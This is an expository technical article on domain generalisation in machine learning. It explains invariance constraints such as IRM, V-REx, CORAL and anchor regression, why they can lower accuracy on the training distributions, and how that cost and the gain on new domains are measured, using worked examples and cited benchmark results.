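# Domain generalisation: the cost in training-distribution accuracy and the need for several training distributions

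## Domains, invariance constraints and the accuracy they are measured by

Domain generalisation is a branch of machine learning that aims to train models that work on data from sources absent from training, such as a new hospital or camera. Its methods use labelled data from several sources and constrain the model to use only patterns that hold in all of them. This constraint can lower accuracy on the training sources, and it rules out no patterns when all the data come from one source.

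*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in the first country's photographs, against 90% in the second's. This difference suggests that the link between grass and cows depends on where people took the pictures and not on what a cow looks like. The animal's shape, by contrast, predicts the label equally well in both countries.

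Shuffling the two collections together destroys this evidence. If they are the same size, 85% of the cows in the combined collection stand on grass, and nothing in it shows that grass is a less reliable cue than shape. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that such shuffling is routine. The handwritten digits in the NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the popular MNIST dataset shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers.

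### Domains and features

A domain is one source of data with its own distribution; many papers say "environment" for the same thing. What counts as a domain depends on the task. In the benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled from ten real-world datasets, the domains of one dataset are 5 hospitals, those of another are 323 wildlife cameras, and those of a third are some 120,000 molecular scaffolds. Formally, each domain $e$ has a probability distribution over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, and a model $f$ has a risk in that domain,

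$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on fresh examples from the training domains. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from domains absent from training. Papers differ on which OOD figure they want to improve: Koh and colleagues typically look at the average over the test domains, whereas Arjovsky and colleagues define the goal as a low risk in the worst domain that could arise.

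Ordinary training ignores the boundaries between domains. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools the training data and minimises the average error, which for domains of equal size amounts to

$$\min_f \sum_e R_e(f).$$

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with an example that can be solved by hand. A quantity $X_1$ causes the label $Y$, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$, with noise of variance 1. $X_1$ also has variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The best linear rule for predicting $Y$ from both quantities gives $X_1$ a weight of 0.09 and $X_2$ a weight of 0.91 in the first domain, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The best rule from $X_1$ alone has a weight of 1 in both. $X_1$ is an invariant feature, one whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. $X_2$ is a spurious feature, one that predicts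 the label in the training domains but whose relation to it can change elsewhere. If a new domain fixed $X_2$ at a million regardless of $Y$, the error of any rule that gives $X_2$ weight would be very large.

A spurious feature can still be a strong predictor in the training domains. The rule from $X_1$ alone has an average squared error of 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other, while the best rule with both features stays below 1 in each. Invariance by itself is also not worth much, because a rule that ignores the features and always predicts the same value is perfectly invariant. The methods below therefore keep the training error in the objective.

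Domain generalisation is closely related to domain adaptation, and some methods developed for one have been applied to the other. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes them by the data available during training. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner has unlabelled inputs from the test domain, such as a new hospital's scans without the diagnoses. In domain generalisation, it has no data from the test domain, so it has to assume that whatever stays constant across the training domains will stay constant in the test domain too.

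### The constraints

Most of the methods add a penalty to the ERM objective:

$$\min_f \sum_e R_e(f) + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}(f).$$

The invariance weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the constraint counts relative to training error, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM. The model consists of a featuriser $\phi$, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a classifier $w$, which turns those numbers into a prediction. The methods differ in what they require to match across domains.

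One family requires the features themselves to have the same distribution everywhere. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, penalise the distance between the covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ of the $d$ features in two domains:

$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_1 - C_2 \rVert_F^2 .$$

The features should have the same variances and covariances in both domains. Sun and Saenko note that a network could satisfy this trivially by mapping every image to a single point, but then no classifier could recover the label. They therefore trained on both losses at once and set $\lambda$ so that the two were roughly equal at the end of training.

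Domain-adversarial training, which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, introduced, pursues the same end with a second classifier $c$ that tries to tell which domain an example came from:

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\;\max_{c}\;\; L_{\text{label}}(w \circ \phi) - \lambda\, L_{\text{domain}}(c \circ \phi).$$

Training adjusts the domain classifier to lower its error and the featuriser to raise that error, which favours features from which the domain is hard to guess. This method and CORAL began in domain adaptation, where one of the two domains was the unlabelled test domain. For domain generalisation, researchers apply them among the training domains instead. The version of CORAL in the later benchmarks also matches the means of the features.

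Matching feature distributions can enforce the wrong invariance. Suppose that 70% of the pictures in one country show cows and only 30% in the other. A feature that detects cows perfectly then has a different distribution in each country, and the penalty counts against it, although it is exactly the feature one would want. Arjovsky and colleagues raise this objection in general form, and their own method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), puts the requirement on the relation between features and label:

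$$\min_{\phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \phi) \text{ for every training domain } e.$$

The same classifier on the features must be the best possible in every training domain. Landscape alone does not meet this condition, because the best classifier based on it differs between the two countries. If cows and camels are equally common, and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass, a green picture shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second.

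The exact problem is hard to solve, because every constraint contains an optimisation of its own. The practical form, IRMv1, replaces the classifier with a fixed multiplier of 1.0 and penalises the slope of each domain's risk at that value:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\phi) + \lambda\, \big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R_e(w \cdot \phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big].$$

If scaling all predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in some domain, the slope of the error there is not zero, and training penalises the model. In the cow example, a confidence of 0.85 for every green picture is too high for one country and too low for the other.

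A simpler requirement is that the model do equally well everywhere. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes V-REx, which penalises the variance of the risks over the $m$ training domains:

$$\min_f \sum_e R_e(f) + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big).$$

Requiring equal risk across domains rules out a landscape rule that errs on 20% of the pictures from one country and 10% from the other, but allows a shape rule that errs equally often in both. The penalty can fall either because risk falls in the worse domain or because it rises in the better one. The paper explicitly accepts the second outcome, since good OOD performance may require higher training risk. It also acknowledges that if one domain is inherently noisier than another, equal risks may force predictions on the cleaner domain to be as bad as those on the noisier one, even though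 better predictions were possible.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) often appears beside these methods in comparisons, although it is not strictly an invariance constraint. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied it with neural networks. It minimises the error of whichever domain, or predefined group of examples, is currently worst:

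$$\min_f \max_e R_e(f).$$

This formula does not require anything to match across domains. If shape alone gives an error of 25% in both countries and landscape gives at most 20% in each, Group DRO selects landscape. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under standard regularity conditions, that a solution of such a worst-case problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the domain risks, so the method behaves like ERM with the domains in different proportions. This is useful when the test data will be a new mixture of familiar domains, or when the aim is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, but it helps less when the spurious link reverses in the test domain.

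### How strong to make the constraint

A larger $\lambda$ gives more invariance but not necessarily a better model on new domains. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varies $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 on one split of PACS, a benchmark whose domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. As $\lambda$ rose, the features carried less information about the domain, and at 10 a probe predicted the domain only slightly better than chance. Accuracy on the unseen domain peaked at $\lambda = 0.01$ and then fell sharply. This is a single diagnostic split, but it illustrates why a reported loss of accuracy from a constraint means little without the value of $\lambda$ used.

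Researchers therefore need a rule for model selection, the choice of settings and stopping point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe a common rule, which is to hold back part of each training domain, pool the held-back parts and keep the model that is most accurate on them. This rule selects for ID accuracy, so it favours constraint weights at which the constraint lowers ID accuracy only a little, and possibly has little effect of any kind. A small measured drop in ID accuracy may therefore partly reflect the selection rule. Koh and colleagues instead chose settings using a separate set of unseen domains, and they note that this made their ID figures slightly lower than they could have been.

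### Accuracy cost, shift gap and OOD gain

Three differences in accuracy are easy to confuse. The accuracy cost is the ID accuracy of ERM minus that of the constrained model. The shift gap is a single model's ID accuracy minus its own OOD accuracy, so ERM has one too. The OOD gain, which the constraint is meant to produce, is the OOD accuracy of the constrained model minus that of ERM.

ERM's shift gap minus the constrained model's shift gap equals the ID accuracy lost under the constraint plus the OOD accuracy gained. A paper can therefore report a smaller gap without any improvement on new domains. For example, if a constraint lowered ID accuracy by five points and left OOD accuracy unchanged, the gap would narrow by five points.

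*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports results on Colored MNIST, where the task is to classify whether a handwritten digit is below 5. Colour matches the label in 80% of examples in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% in the test domain. A rule that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy in any domain. ERM scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test domain; V-REx scored 71.5% and 68.7%. V-REx's training accuracy was therefore 15.9 points lower, but its OOD gain was 51.6 points and the shift gap fell from 70.3 points to 2.8. Some results in that comparison come from settings tuned on the test domain, so the gain may be overstated.

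### Why training examples are a poor measure of the cost

The 15.9-point drop in accuracy is overstated because it is measured on the training examples. Averaged over the two training domains, colour agrees with the label in 85% of cases and shape in only 75%. Colour is therefore the better predictor when the two conflict, and no rule can be expected to exceed 85% on new examples from these domains. The 2.4 points by which ERM exceeds 85% come from fitting the noise in particular training images.

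In a large network, accuracy on the training examples can also completely hide a difference between methods. A model that fits every training example perfectly has zero error in every domain. The worst domain's error and the variance between domains are therefore also zero, so the model meets the requirements of Group DRO and V-REx on the training data whatever features it relies on. Sagawa and colleagues observed this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. With standard settings, both ERM and Group DRO reached 100% accuracy on the training examples. On new images, ERM and Group DRO had average accuracies of 97.3% and 97.4%, but worst-group accuracies of 60.0% and 76.9%.

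Early stopping kept both methods from memorising the data, but training accuracy then erred in the opposite direction, overstating ERM's lead over Group DRO. On Waterbirds, the lead was 6.1 points on training examples but only 0.6 on fresh ones. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, it was 5.4 points on training examples and 1.4 on fresh ones. Estimating the loss in accuracy therefore requires held-out examples from the training domains.

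### Why two test sets are hard to compare

The shift gap is also hard to interpret because it compares scores on two different sets of data. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting wheat heads in field photographs. The training images come from Europe and the test images from other continents, where growers may plant wheat more densely. Dense wheat is harder to count wherever the training images come from, so a lower score on the test images combines the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the images.

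The usual procedure, called train-to-train, trains a model on the training domains and measures ID accuracy on held-out examples from those same domains. On the wheat data, this accuracy was 77.1%, against 51.2% on the test domains, a gap of 25.9 points. The alternative, mixed-to-test, compares two models with different training data on the same test images. For the wheat data, half of the test images replaced an equal number of the original training images, and both models were scored on the other half. The model trained on this mixture reached 63.3%, and the model trained only on European images reached 49.6%. The smaller gap of 13.7 points suggests that nearly half of the original difference arose because the test images were harder.

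The breakdown by site supports that reading. At one American site, accuracy was only 34.7% even when the training set included images from there, and 16.0% when it did not. At a Canadian site, accuracy was 78.3% with local images in the training set and 77.1% without them, so leaving them out made little difference.

Mixed-to-test needs plenty of labelled data from the test domains, and Koh and colleagues warn that it may understate what is achievable, because one model has to fit both distributions. Training a model on the test domains alone would give the cleanest comparison, but none of their datasets had enough test data to match the size of the training set. They relied on train-to-train for datasets whose many domains are split at random between training and test, such as the wildlife cameras, because the two sets should then be about equally difficult.

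The accuracy cost and the OOD gain avoid the problem because each compares two models on the same test set. A hard test set can still change the size of the cost or the gain, but its difficulty cannot be mistaken for an effect of the constraint.

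## Theory: why a constraint can lower accuracy on the training distributions

Suppose that a learner may choose any predictor from a set $\mathcal{F}$, and that an invariance constraint leaves only a subset $\mathcal{F}_{\text{inv}}$ to choose from. The best predictor in the subset also belongs to the full set, so on the training distribution

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{inv}}} R_{\text{train}}(f) \;\ge\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} R_{\text{train}}(f).$$

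The inequality holds for any constraint and any loss. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) state it for linear prediction, with the causal rule on the left and ordinary least squares on the right, and note that the difference between the two sides can be large.

The size of the difference depends on how much predictive information the constraint removes. If a model has to work from features $Z = \phi(X)$ instead of the full input, the lowest cross-entropy loss it can reach is $H(Y \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows $Z$. The loss therefore rises by

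$$H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X) = I(Y;X) - I(Y;Z),$$

where the mutual information $I(Y;X)$ measures how far knowledge of $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. With squared error, variances take the place of entropies.

A higher loss does not always mean lower accuracy. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A feature $X_1$ agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training domains, and a feature $X_2$ agrees with it 89% of the time in one and 60% in the other. The most accurate rule follows $X_1$ whenever the two disagree, so accuracy is 90% with or without $X_2$. Removing $X_2$ still raises the lowest possible average squared error from 0.32 to 0.36, because a model that uses both features can make more confident predictions when they agree. Accuracy falls only if the discarded feature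 would sometimes have changed the decision, as colour does in Colored MNIST.

The inequality also assumes unlimited data. On a finite sample, ERM can overfit, and a constraint may then raise ID accuracy by stopping the model from using patterns that hold only by chance.

### The cost in the IRM example

The linear example of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, allows an exact calculation. In the training domain with noise variance 10,

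$$Y = X_1 + N_1, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(N_1) = 10, \quad \mathrm{Var}(N_2) = 1.$$

The invariant rule predicts $\hat{Y} = X_1$. Its error is $N_1$, so its expected squared error is 10. The best rule with both features treats them as two noisy readings of $Y$ and weights each by the inverse of its noise variance, which gives

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X_1 + 10\,X_2}{11}, \qquad Y - \hat{Y} = \frac{N_1 - 10\,N_2}{11}.$$

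Its expected squared error is $(10 + 100)/121 = 10/11$, or about 0.91. In this domain the constraint makes the squared error eleven times as large.

Now suppose that $X_2$ becomes noisier in a new domain, so that $N_2$ has variance $v$ instead of 1. The invariant rule still has an error of 10, while the error of the two-feature rule becomes

$$\frac{10 + 100v}{121}.$$

The two are equal at $v = 12$. The invariant rule wins only if the noise variance of $X_2$ grows more than twelvefold.

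| Noise variance $v$ of $X_2$ | Two-feature rule from training | Invariant rule | Two-feature rule refitted to the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0.91 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 4.21 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 12 | 10.00 | 10 | 5.45 |
| 20 | 16.61 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 50 | 41.40 | 10 | 8.33 |

The last column is given by $10v/(10+v)$, which is below 10 for every finite $v$. However noisy $X_2$ becomes, it still carries some information about $Y$, and a model trained on labelled data from the new domain could use it. The invariant rule is preferable only because the learner has no such data from which to estimate the right weight for $X_2$.

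Extra noise is a fairly mild change. If $X_2$ is instead always 0 in the new domain, whatever the value of $Y$, the two-feature rule has an error of 18.3. If the link between $Y$ and $X_2$ reverses, so that $X_2 = -Y + N_2$ with the original noise, the error is 70.3. Whether the increase in training error is worth accepting therefore depends on how far the spurious feature is likely to change, and the training error contains no information about that.

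### Making the exchange adjustable

Anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, lets the user choose a point between least squares and the fully invariant rule. It needs an "anchor" $A$, a variable that records where the variation between the data sources comes from, such as an indicator of the domain. Write $P_A$ for the part of a quantity that a linear regression on $A$ explains. The method chooses the coefficients

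$$b^{\gamma} = \arg\min_b \; \mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id} - P_A)(Y - X^{\top} b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A (Y - X^{\top} b)\big)^2\big].$$

When $A$ is a domain indicator, the second term is the squared average error of each domain, and the first is the variation around those averages. At $\gamma = 1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is the same as ERM. A larger $\gamma$ increases the penalty on a rule that predicts too high on average in one domain and too low in another.

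Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear causal model, this objective equals the worst squared error over a set of new domains. In these domains, outside influences shift the variables in the same directions as the anchor did during training, up to a strength set by $\gamma$. The user can therefore interpret $\gamma$ as the size of shift the rule should protect against. Rothenhäusler and colleagues object to fully causal rules mainly because these protect against shifts of unlimited size, which are seldom realistic.

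Their own example shows the exchange in numbers. The anchor $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $H$ is a hidden variable, and

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

where $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. Since $H$ raises both $X$ and $Y$, least squares gives $X$ a weight of 1.67, although its causal effect is 1. In a new domain $X = t + H + \varepsilon_X$, where $t$ is the size of the shift, and a rule with weight $b$ has an expected squared error of

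$$(1-b)^2 t^2 + (3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1.$$

The training domains correspond to $t = 1$ and $t = -1$. Anchor regression gives the weight $b^{\gamma} = (\gamma + 4)/(\gamma + 2)$, which leads to the following errors.

| Rule | Weight on $X$ | Training error | Error at $t = 2.24$ | Error at $t = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares ($\gamma = 1$) | 1.67 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma = 5$) | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 5.33 |
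| Causal rule ($\gamma \to \infty$) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal rule adds 1.33 to the training error and has lower error than least squares only at shifts larger than 2, twice the size of those in training. The rule with $\gamma = 5$ adds about 0.4 and has lower error than the causal rule at shifts up to 3.46. It therefore provides most of the protection against moderate shifts with about a third of the increase in training error that full invariance requires. This ratio is specific to the example.

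A causal rule also protects only against some kinds of shift. In a variant of the example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden variable $H$ instead of $X$. The causal rule then did worse than both least squares and anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ at every size of shift they plotted. A constrained model can lose accuracy on the training distributions and gain none on a new domain if that domain differs in a way the constraint does not address.

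Anchor regression requires a recorded anchor, a linear model and shifts that add to the variables. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) drop these requirements for linear prediction from two training domains and assume only finite variances. Their objective is the average risk over the two domains plus $\gamma/2$ times a penalty built from the difference between the two risks. As $\gamma$ grows, the fitted predictor moves from least squares to one where the risk difference has zero gradient. They prove that the objective equals the worst risk over a set of new domains that extend the differences between the two observed ones.

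Their formula for the limiting rule, applied to the IRM example with noise variances of 10 and 20, gives $X_1$ a weight of 0 and $X_2$, the spurious feature, a weight of 1. This is correct for the set of domains considered. The two training domains differ only in $\sigma^2$, and the rule's mean squared error is 1 in both and would stay at 1 if $\sigma^2$ rose further. The rule would fail if the relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ changed, but that relation is the same in both training domains. The rule also raises training error only slightly, from 0.91 to 1 in the first domain. Berarducci and colleagues separate robustness from causality for this reason, and recover the causal rule only under a further condition on how its errors relate to the features, which this example violates.

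### Features that must hide the domain

Domain-adversarial training and similar methods require the features to have the same distribution in every domain. When label frequencies differ between domains, this requirement forces errors even if the input determines the label perfectly.

In the earlier illustration, 70% of the pictures from one country and 30% of those from the other show cows. If the features $Z$ are independent of the country, any classifier that uses only them must label the same share $q$ of the pictures as cows in both countries. It then mislabels at least $|0.7 - q|$ of the pictures from the first country and $|0.3 - q|$ of those from the second. These two error rates sum to at least 0.4, so with equally large collections the average error is at least 20%, whereas a perfect shape detector would make no errors.

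Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, prove the corresponding result for cross-entropy loss. Let $A$ be the domain, with two possible values, and let $Y$ be a binary label. Define

$$\Delta = \big|\Pr(Y = 1 \mid A = 0) - \Pr(Y = 1 \mid A = 1)\big|.$$

If the input determines both $Y$ and $A$, and $Z$ is independent of $A$, then every classifier $h$ satisfies

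$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(Y, h(Z))] \;\ge\; \Delta \cdot H(A).$$

In the cow example, $\Delta = 0.4$ and $H(A)$ is 1 bit, so the loss is at least 0.4 bits. Some set of features reaches this bound exactly, so a better training algorithm could not lower the bound.

The bound shrinks when one domain supplies most of the data. With 90% of the pictures from the first country, $H(A)$ falls to 0.47 bits and the bound to 0.19 bits. Zhao and colleagues explain that the model can then concentrate its errors in the smaller domain, so a low average error may hide a high error there. If the model calls 70% of the pictures from each country cows, it can be perfect on the large collection and wrong on 40% of the small one, for an average error of 4%.

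Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, approach the problem from the other side and ask how much invariance a model can have without losing any accuracy. They measure invariance by $H(d \mid h)$, the uncertainty about the domain $d$ that remains for someone who sees the features $h$. Its maximum is $H(d)$, at which the features reveal nothing. If the input determines the label and the features preserve all information about it, the highest attainable value is

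$$H(d \mid h) = H(d \mid y).$$

Features that contain all the information about the label $Y$ also contain any information $Y$ carries about the domain $A$. Zhao and colleagues derive the same limit in terms of mutual information, showing that features that lose no information about $Y$ must keep at least $I(A;Y)$ of information about $A$.

For the cow pictures, $H(d)$ is 1 bit and $H(d \mid y)$ is 0.88 bits. Someone who knows only that a picture shows a cow can guess its country correctly 70% of the time. A domain classifier's 70% accuracy is therefore not evidence that the features contain superfluous information, and training that lowers it to 50% has to remove information about the animal. Akuzawa and colleagues instead train the features so that the domain classifier's output matches the frequencies $p(d \mid y)$, whereas the usual adversarial objective trains them to mislead the classifier.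 On one synthetic dataset and three real ones, they report higher accuracy on unseen domains than with the usual objective.

Labels and domains often depend on each other in practice. Akuzawa and colleagues cite WISDM, among other examples. It is a dataset of movement recordings from wearable devices in which each wearer is a domain. Some unathletic participants avoided jogging and climbing stairs, and the organisers added other activities after the first participants had finished. Without assuming that the input determines the label, Akuzawa and colleagues prove a conflict between full invariance and accuracy only if the information that the domain carries about the label exceeds the label noise, which is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known, $I(d;y) > H(y \mid x)$.

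For regression, Zhao and colleagues derive the whole curve between full accuracy and full invariance. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the target and a numerical domain variable, and $\alpha$ the share of the domain variable's variance that the features may still explain. Rearranged, their bound says that the features lose at least the following share of the target's variance:

$$\Big(\rho\sqrt{1-\alpha} - \sqrt{\alpha\,(1-\rho^2)}\Big)^2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le \rho^2.$$

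With $\rho = 0.4$, full invariance ($\alpha = 0$) loses at least 16% of the variance. If the features may explain 1% of the domain variable, the minimum loss falls to 9.4%, and at 4% it is 4.4%. The bound is exact for Gaussian features. The minimum loss rises by far the fastest as the last small amount of domain information is removed, which is an argument for a moderate invariance weight even without considering accuracy on new domains.

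### Matching features within each class

A constraint can avoid the cost of unequal label frequencies by comparing features only among examples with the same label. Shui, Wang and Gagné (2021), in *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization*, distinguish this conditional matching from overall matching. For two domains the requirements are

$$\text{overall: } p_1(z) = p_2(z), \qquad\qquad \text{conditional: } p_1(z \mid y) = p_2(z \mid y) \text{ for every } y.$$

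The perfect cow detector violates the overall requirement but satisfies the conditional one, because it responds to every cow and no camel in both countries. The conditional requirement therefore does not force the 20% error.

How the two requirements relate depends on the label frequencies. If features match within each class and the label is binary, with shares $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ of positive examples in the two domains, then

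$$p_1(z) - p_2(z) = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)\,\big(p(z \mid y{=}1) - p(z \mid y{=}0)\big).$$

When each class has the same share in every domain, conditional matching therefore implies overall matching. Shui and colleagues prove an approximate version of this for balanced labels, and suggest resampling the training data so that every class is equally common in each domain. Overall matching does not imply conditional matching. If half of the examples in each domain are positive, a feature that equals the label in one domain and its opposite in the other matches overall but not within either class. When the shares differ between domains, features can satisfy both requirements only if they have the same distribution for both labels and so carry no information about the label.

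Akuzawa and colleagues doubted that conditional matching would resolve the conflict, writing that its efficacy "is not obvious". It does resolve the conflict in the case above, where a feature identifies the label without error, but it can fail when the features are imperfect. In the IRM example, the variance of $X_1$ among cases with the same $Y$ is 5 in one training domain and 10 in the other, while $X_2$ given $Y$ has the same distribution in both. Conditional matching would therefore reject the invariant feature, $X_1$, and keep the spurious one, $X_2$. The error in the first domain would again rise only slightly, from 0.91 with both features to 0.95. But the model would have no protection against a change in $X_2$, so a small rise in training error can mean that the constraint has left the spurious feature in place.

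Matching the feature distributions exactly within each class does not guarantee low error in a new domain. Shui and colleagues construct features that match in this way and classify both training domains without error. They show that a new domain at distance $\epsilon$ from one of the training domains can still have an error rate of $\epsilon$. They therefore also require the features to be smooth, so that small changes in the input cannot cause large changes in the features. They acknowledge that too much smoothness hurts prediction, since the smoothest possible features are constant and cannot distinguish the classes.

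### When the cost is zero

A constraint on features does not increase the loss if the discarded features add no information about the label beyond what the remaining features provide. This is always true when the invariant features determine the label. Arjovsky and colleagues make the point for the realisable case, in which some predictor available to the learner has zero error. The best invariant predictor then has zero error in every domain, so no unrestricted predictor can do better.

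The IRM example approaches this case as the noise in $Y$ shrinks. For a general $\sigma^2$ the cost is

$$\sigma^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1} = \frac{\sigma^4}{\sigma^2 + 1},$$

which is 9.09 at $\sigma^2 = 10$, 0.5 at $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 0.009 at $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. With small noise the cost falls with the square of the noise variance, so the invariant features need not determine the label exactly for the cost to be negligible.

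Not every constraint preserves accuracy in this way. The bound of Zhao and colleagues assumes that the input determines the label, yet the forced loss is still $\Delta \cdot H(A)$. A perfect shape detector satisfies the IRM constraint without losing accuracy, but it violates the requirement that the domain be unpredictable from the features. A constraint therefore preserves accuracy only if an invariant feature determines the label and the constraint allows the model to use that feature.

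How common such features are is largely a matter of judgement. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that they may be common in image datasets labelled by people, because annotators work from the image itself and projects often combine several annotators' labels to make the result nearly deterministic. They offer this as a possible explanation for ERM's success in ordinary supervised learning. The Waterbirds results are consistent with this, since the bird alone determines the label and Group DRO lowered average accuracy on fresh images by at most 0.6 points. However, Group DRO does not impose invariance, and the dataset's creators designed it so that the bird would determine the label.

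The condition is less plausible when the label comes from somewhere other than the input. Arjovsky and colleagues mention X-ray images labelled with the result of a biopsy. The image may not be enough to determine the diagnosis, so a clue about the hospital or the patient group could improve the prediction. Akuzawa and colleagues give a similar example from WISDM, where knowing that the wearer is young makes jogging more likely if the movement signal is ambiguous. In both examples, the domain is informative because the invariant evidence is incomplete. Neither paper measures how often this happens, and it can't be inferred from a model's ID accuracy, because an accuracy below 100% may come from too little data as well as from ambiguous inputs.

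### Costs from limited data

When training data are scarce, removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even if the other features determine the label. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with a linear model that has more features than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the training data perfectly, and Khani and Liang assume that training selects the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent does in simple cases.

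Their smallest example has two core features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which determine the target $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and a spurious feature $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. Since $s$ is a function of the core features, it adds no information about $y$. The single training example has $z_1 = 1$, $z_2 = 0$, $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Without $s$, the smallest rule that fits it is $\hat{y} = 2z_1$, which ignores $z_2$ because $z_2$ never varied. With $s$, the smallest rule is

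$$\hat{y} = z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2.$$

Through the spurious feature $s$, the model gives $z_2$ a weight of $\alpha$, while the true weight is 2. Removing $s$ therefore increases the error whenever $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 4 and the test data vary in $z_2$. Outside that range, removal helps. Khani and Liang prove a general condition of this kind. They also show that removal can still increase the error when the data are balanced so that the spurious feature and the label are statistically independent.

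They then tested neural networks on two image datasets and a logistic regression on text. Each image in the first dataset, Double-MNIST, shows two handwritten digits side by side. The label is the left digit, and the right digit belongs to the same class 90% of the time. The "full" model received the images and the right digit's label, and the "core" model received only the images. On CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs, the task was to detect lipstick, and the additional input recorded whether the person wore earrings. The logistic regression classified Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, with or without words for identities such as "gay" or "Chinese" in its input. Training used 1,000 labelled examples for each image task and 500 for the comments.

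| Dataset | Group | Share of data | Full model | Core model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST | All | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| | Same digits | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| | Different digits | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% |
| CelebA | All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| | Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| | Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| | Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
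| | Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Toxic comments | All | 100% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

The changes in accuracy within groups are much larger than the overall losses of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.1 points. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points for people wearing earrings without lipstick and fell by 10.9 points for people wearing both. The average loss is small here partly because gains and losses cancel out.

These experiments withheld an explicit input and did not apply an invariance constraint. On Double-MNIST, the core model could still learn to use the right-hand digit from the image, so the 0.6 points measure the benefit of supplying that digit's label directly. A constraint that suppressed the digit might lower accuracy by more.

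Khani and Liang also found that the difference between the two models on Double-MNIST shrank as they added training data, which supports the explanation that scarce data causes the loss. They then used the full model to label more examples, up to 50,000 images per task, and trained a core model on these predictions together with the true labels. This recovered all of the accuracy lost on Double-MNIST, 0.7 of the 1.0 points lost on CelebA and 0.6 of the 1.1 points lost on the comments. They attribute part of the remaining loss on the comments to the labels themselves, since some remarks are toxic about one group and harmless about another. More unlabelled text would not recover this part, because it comes from a loss of information.

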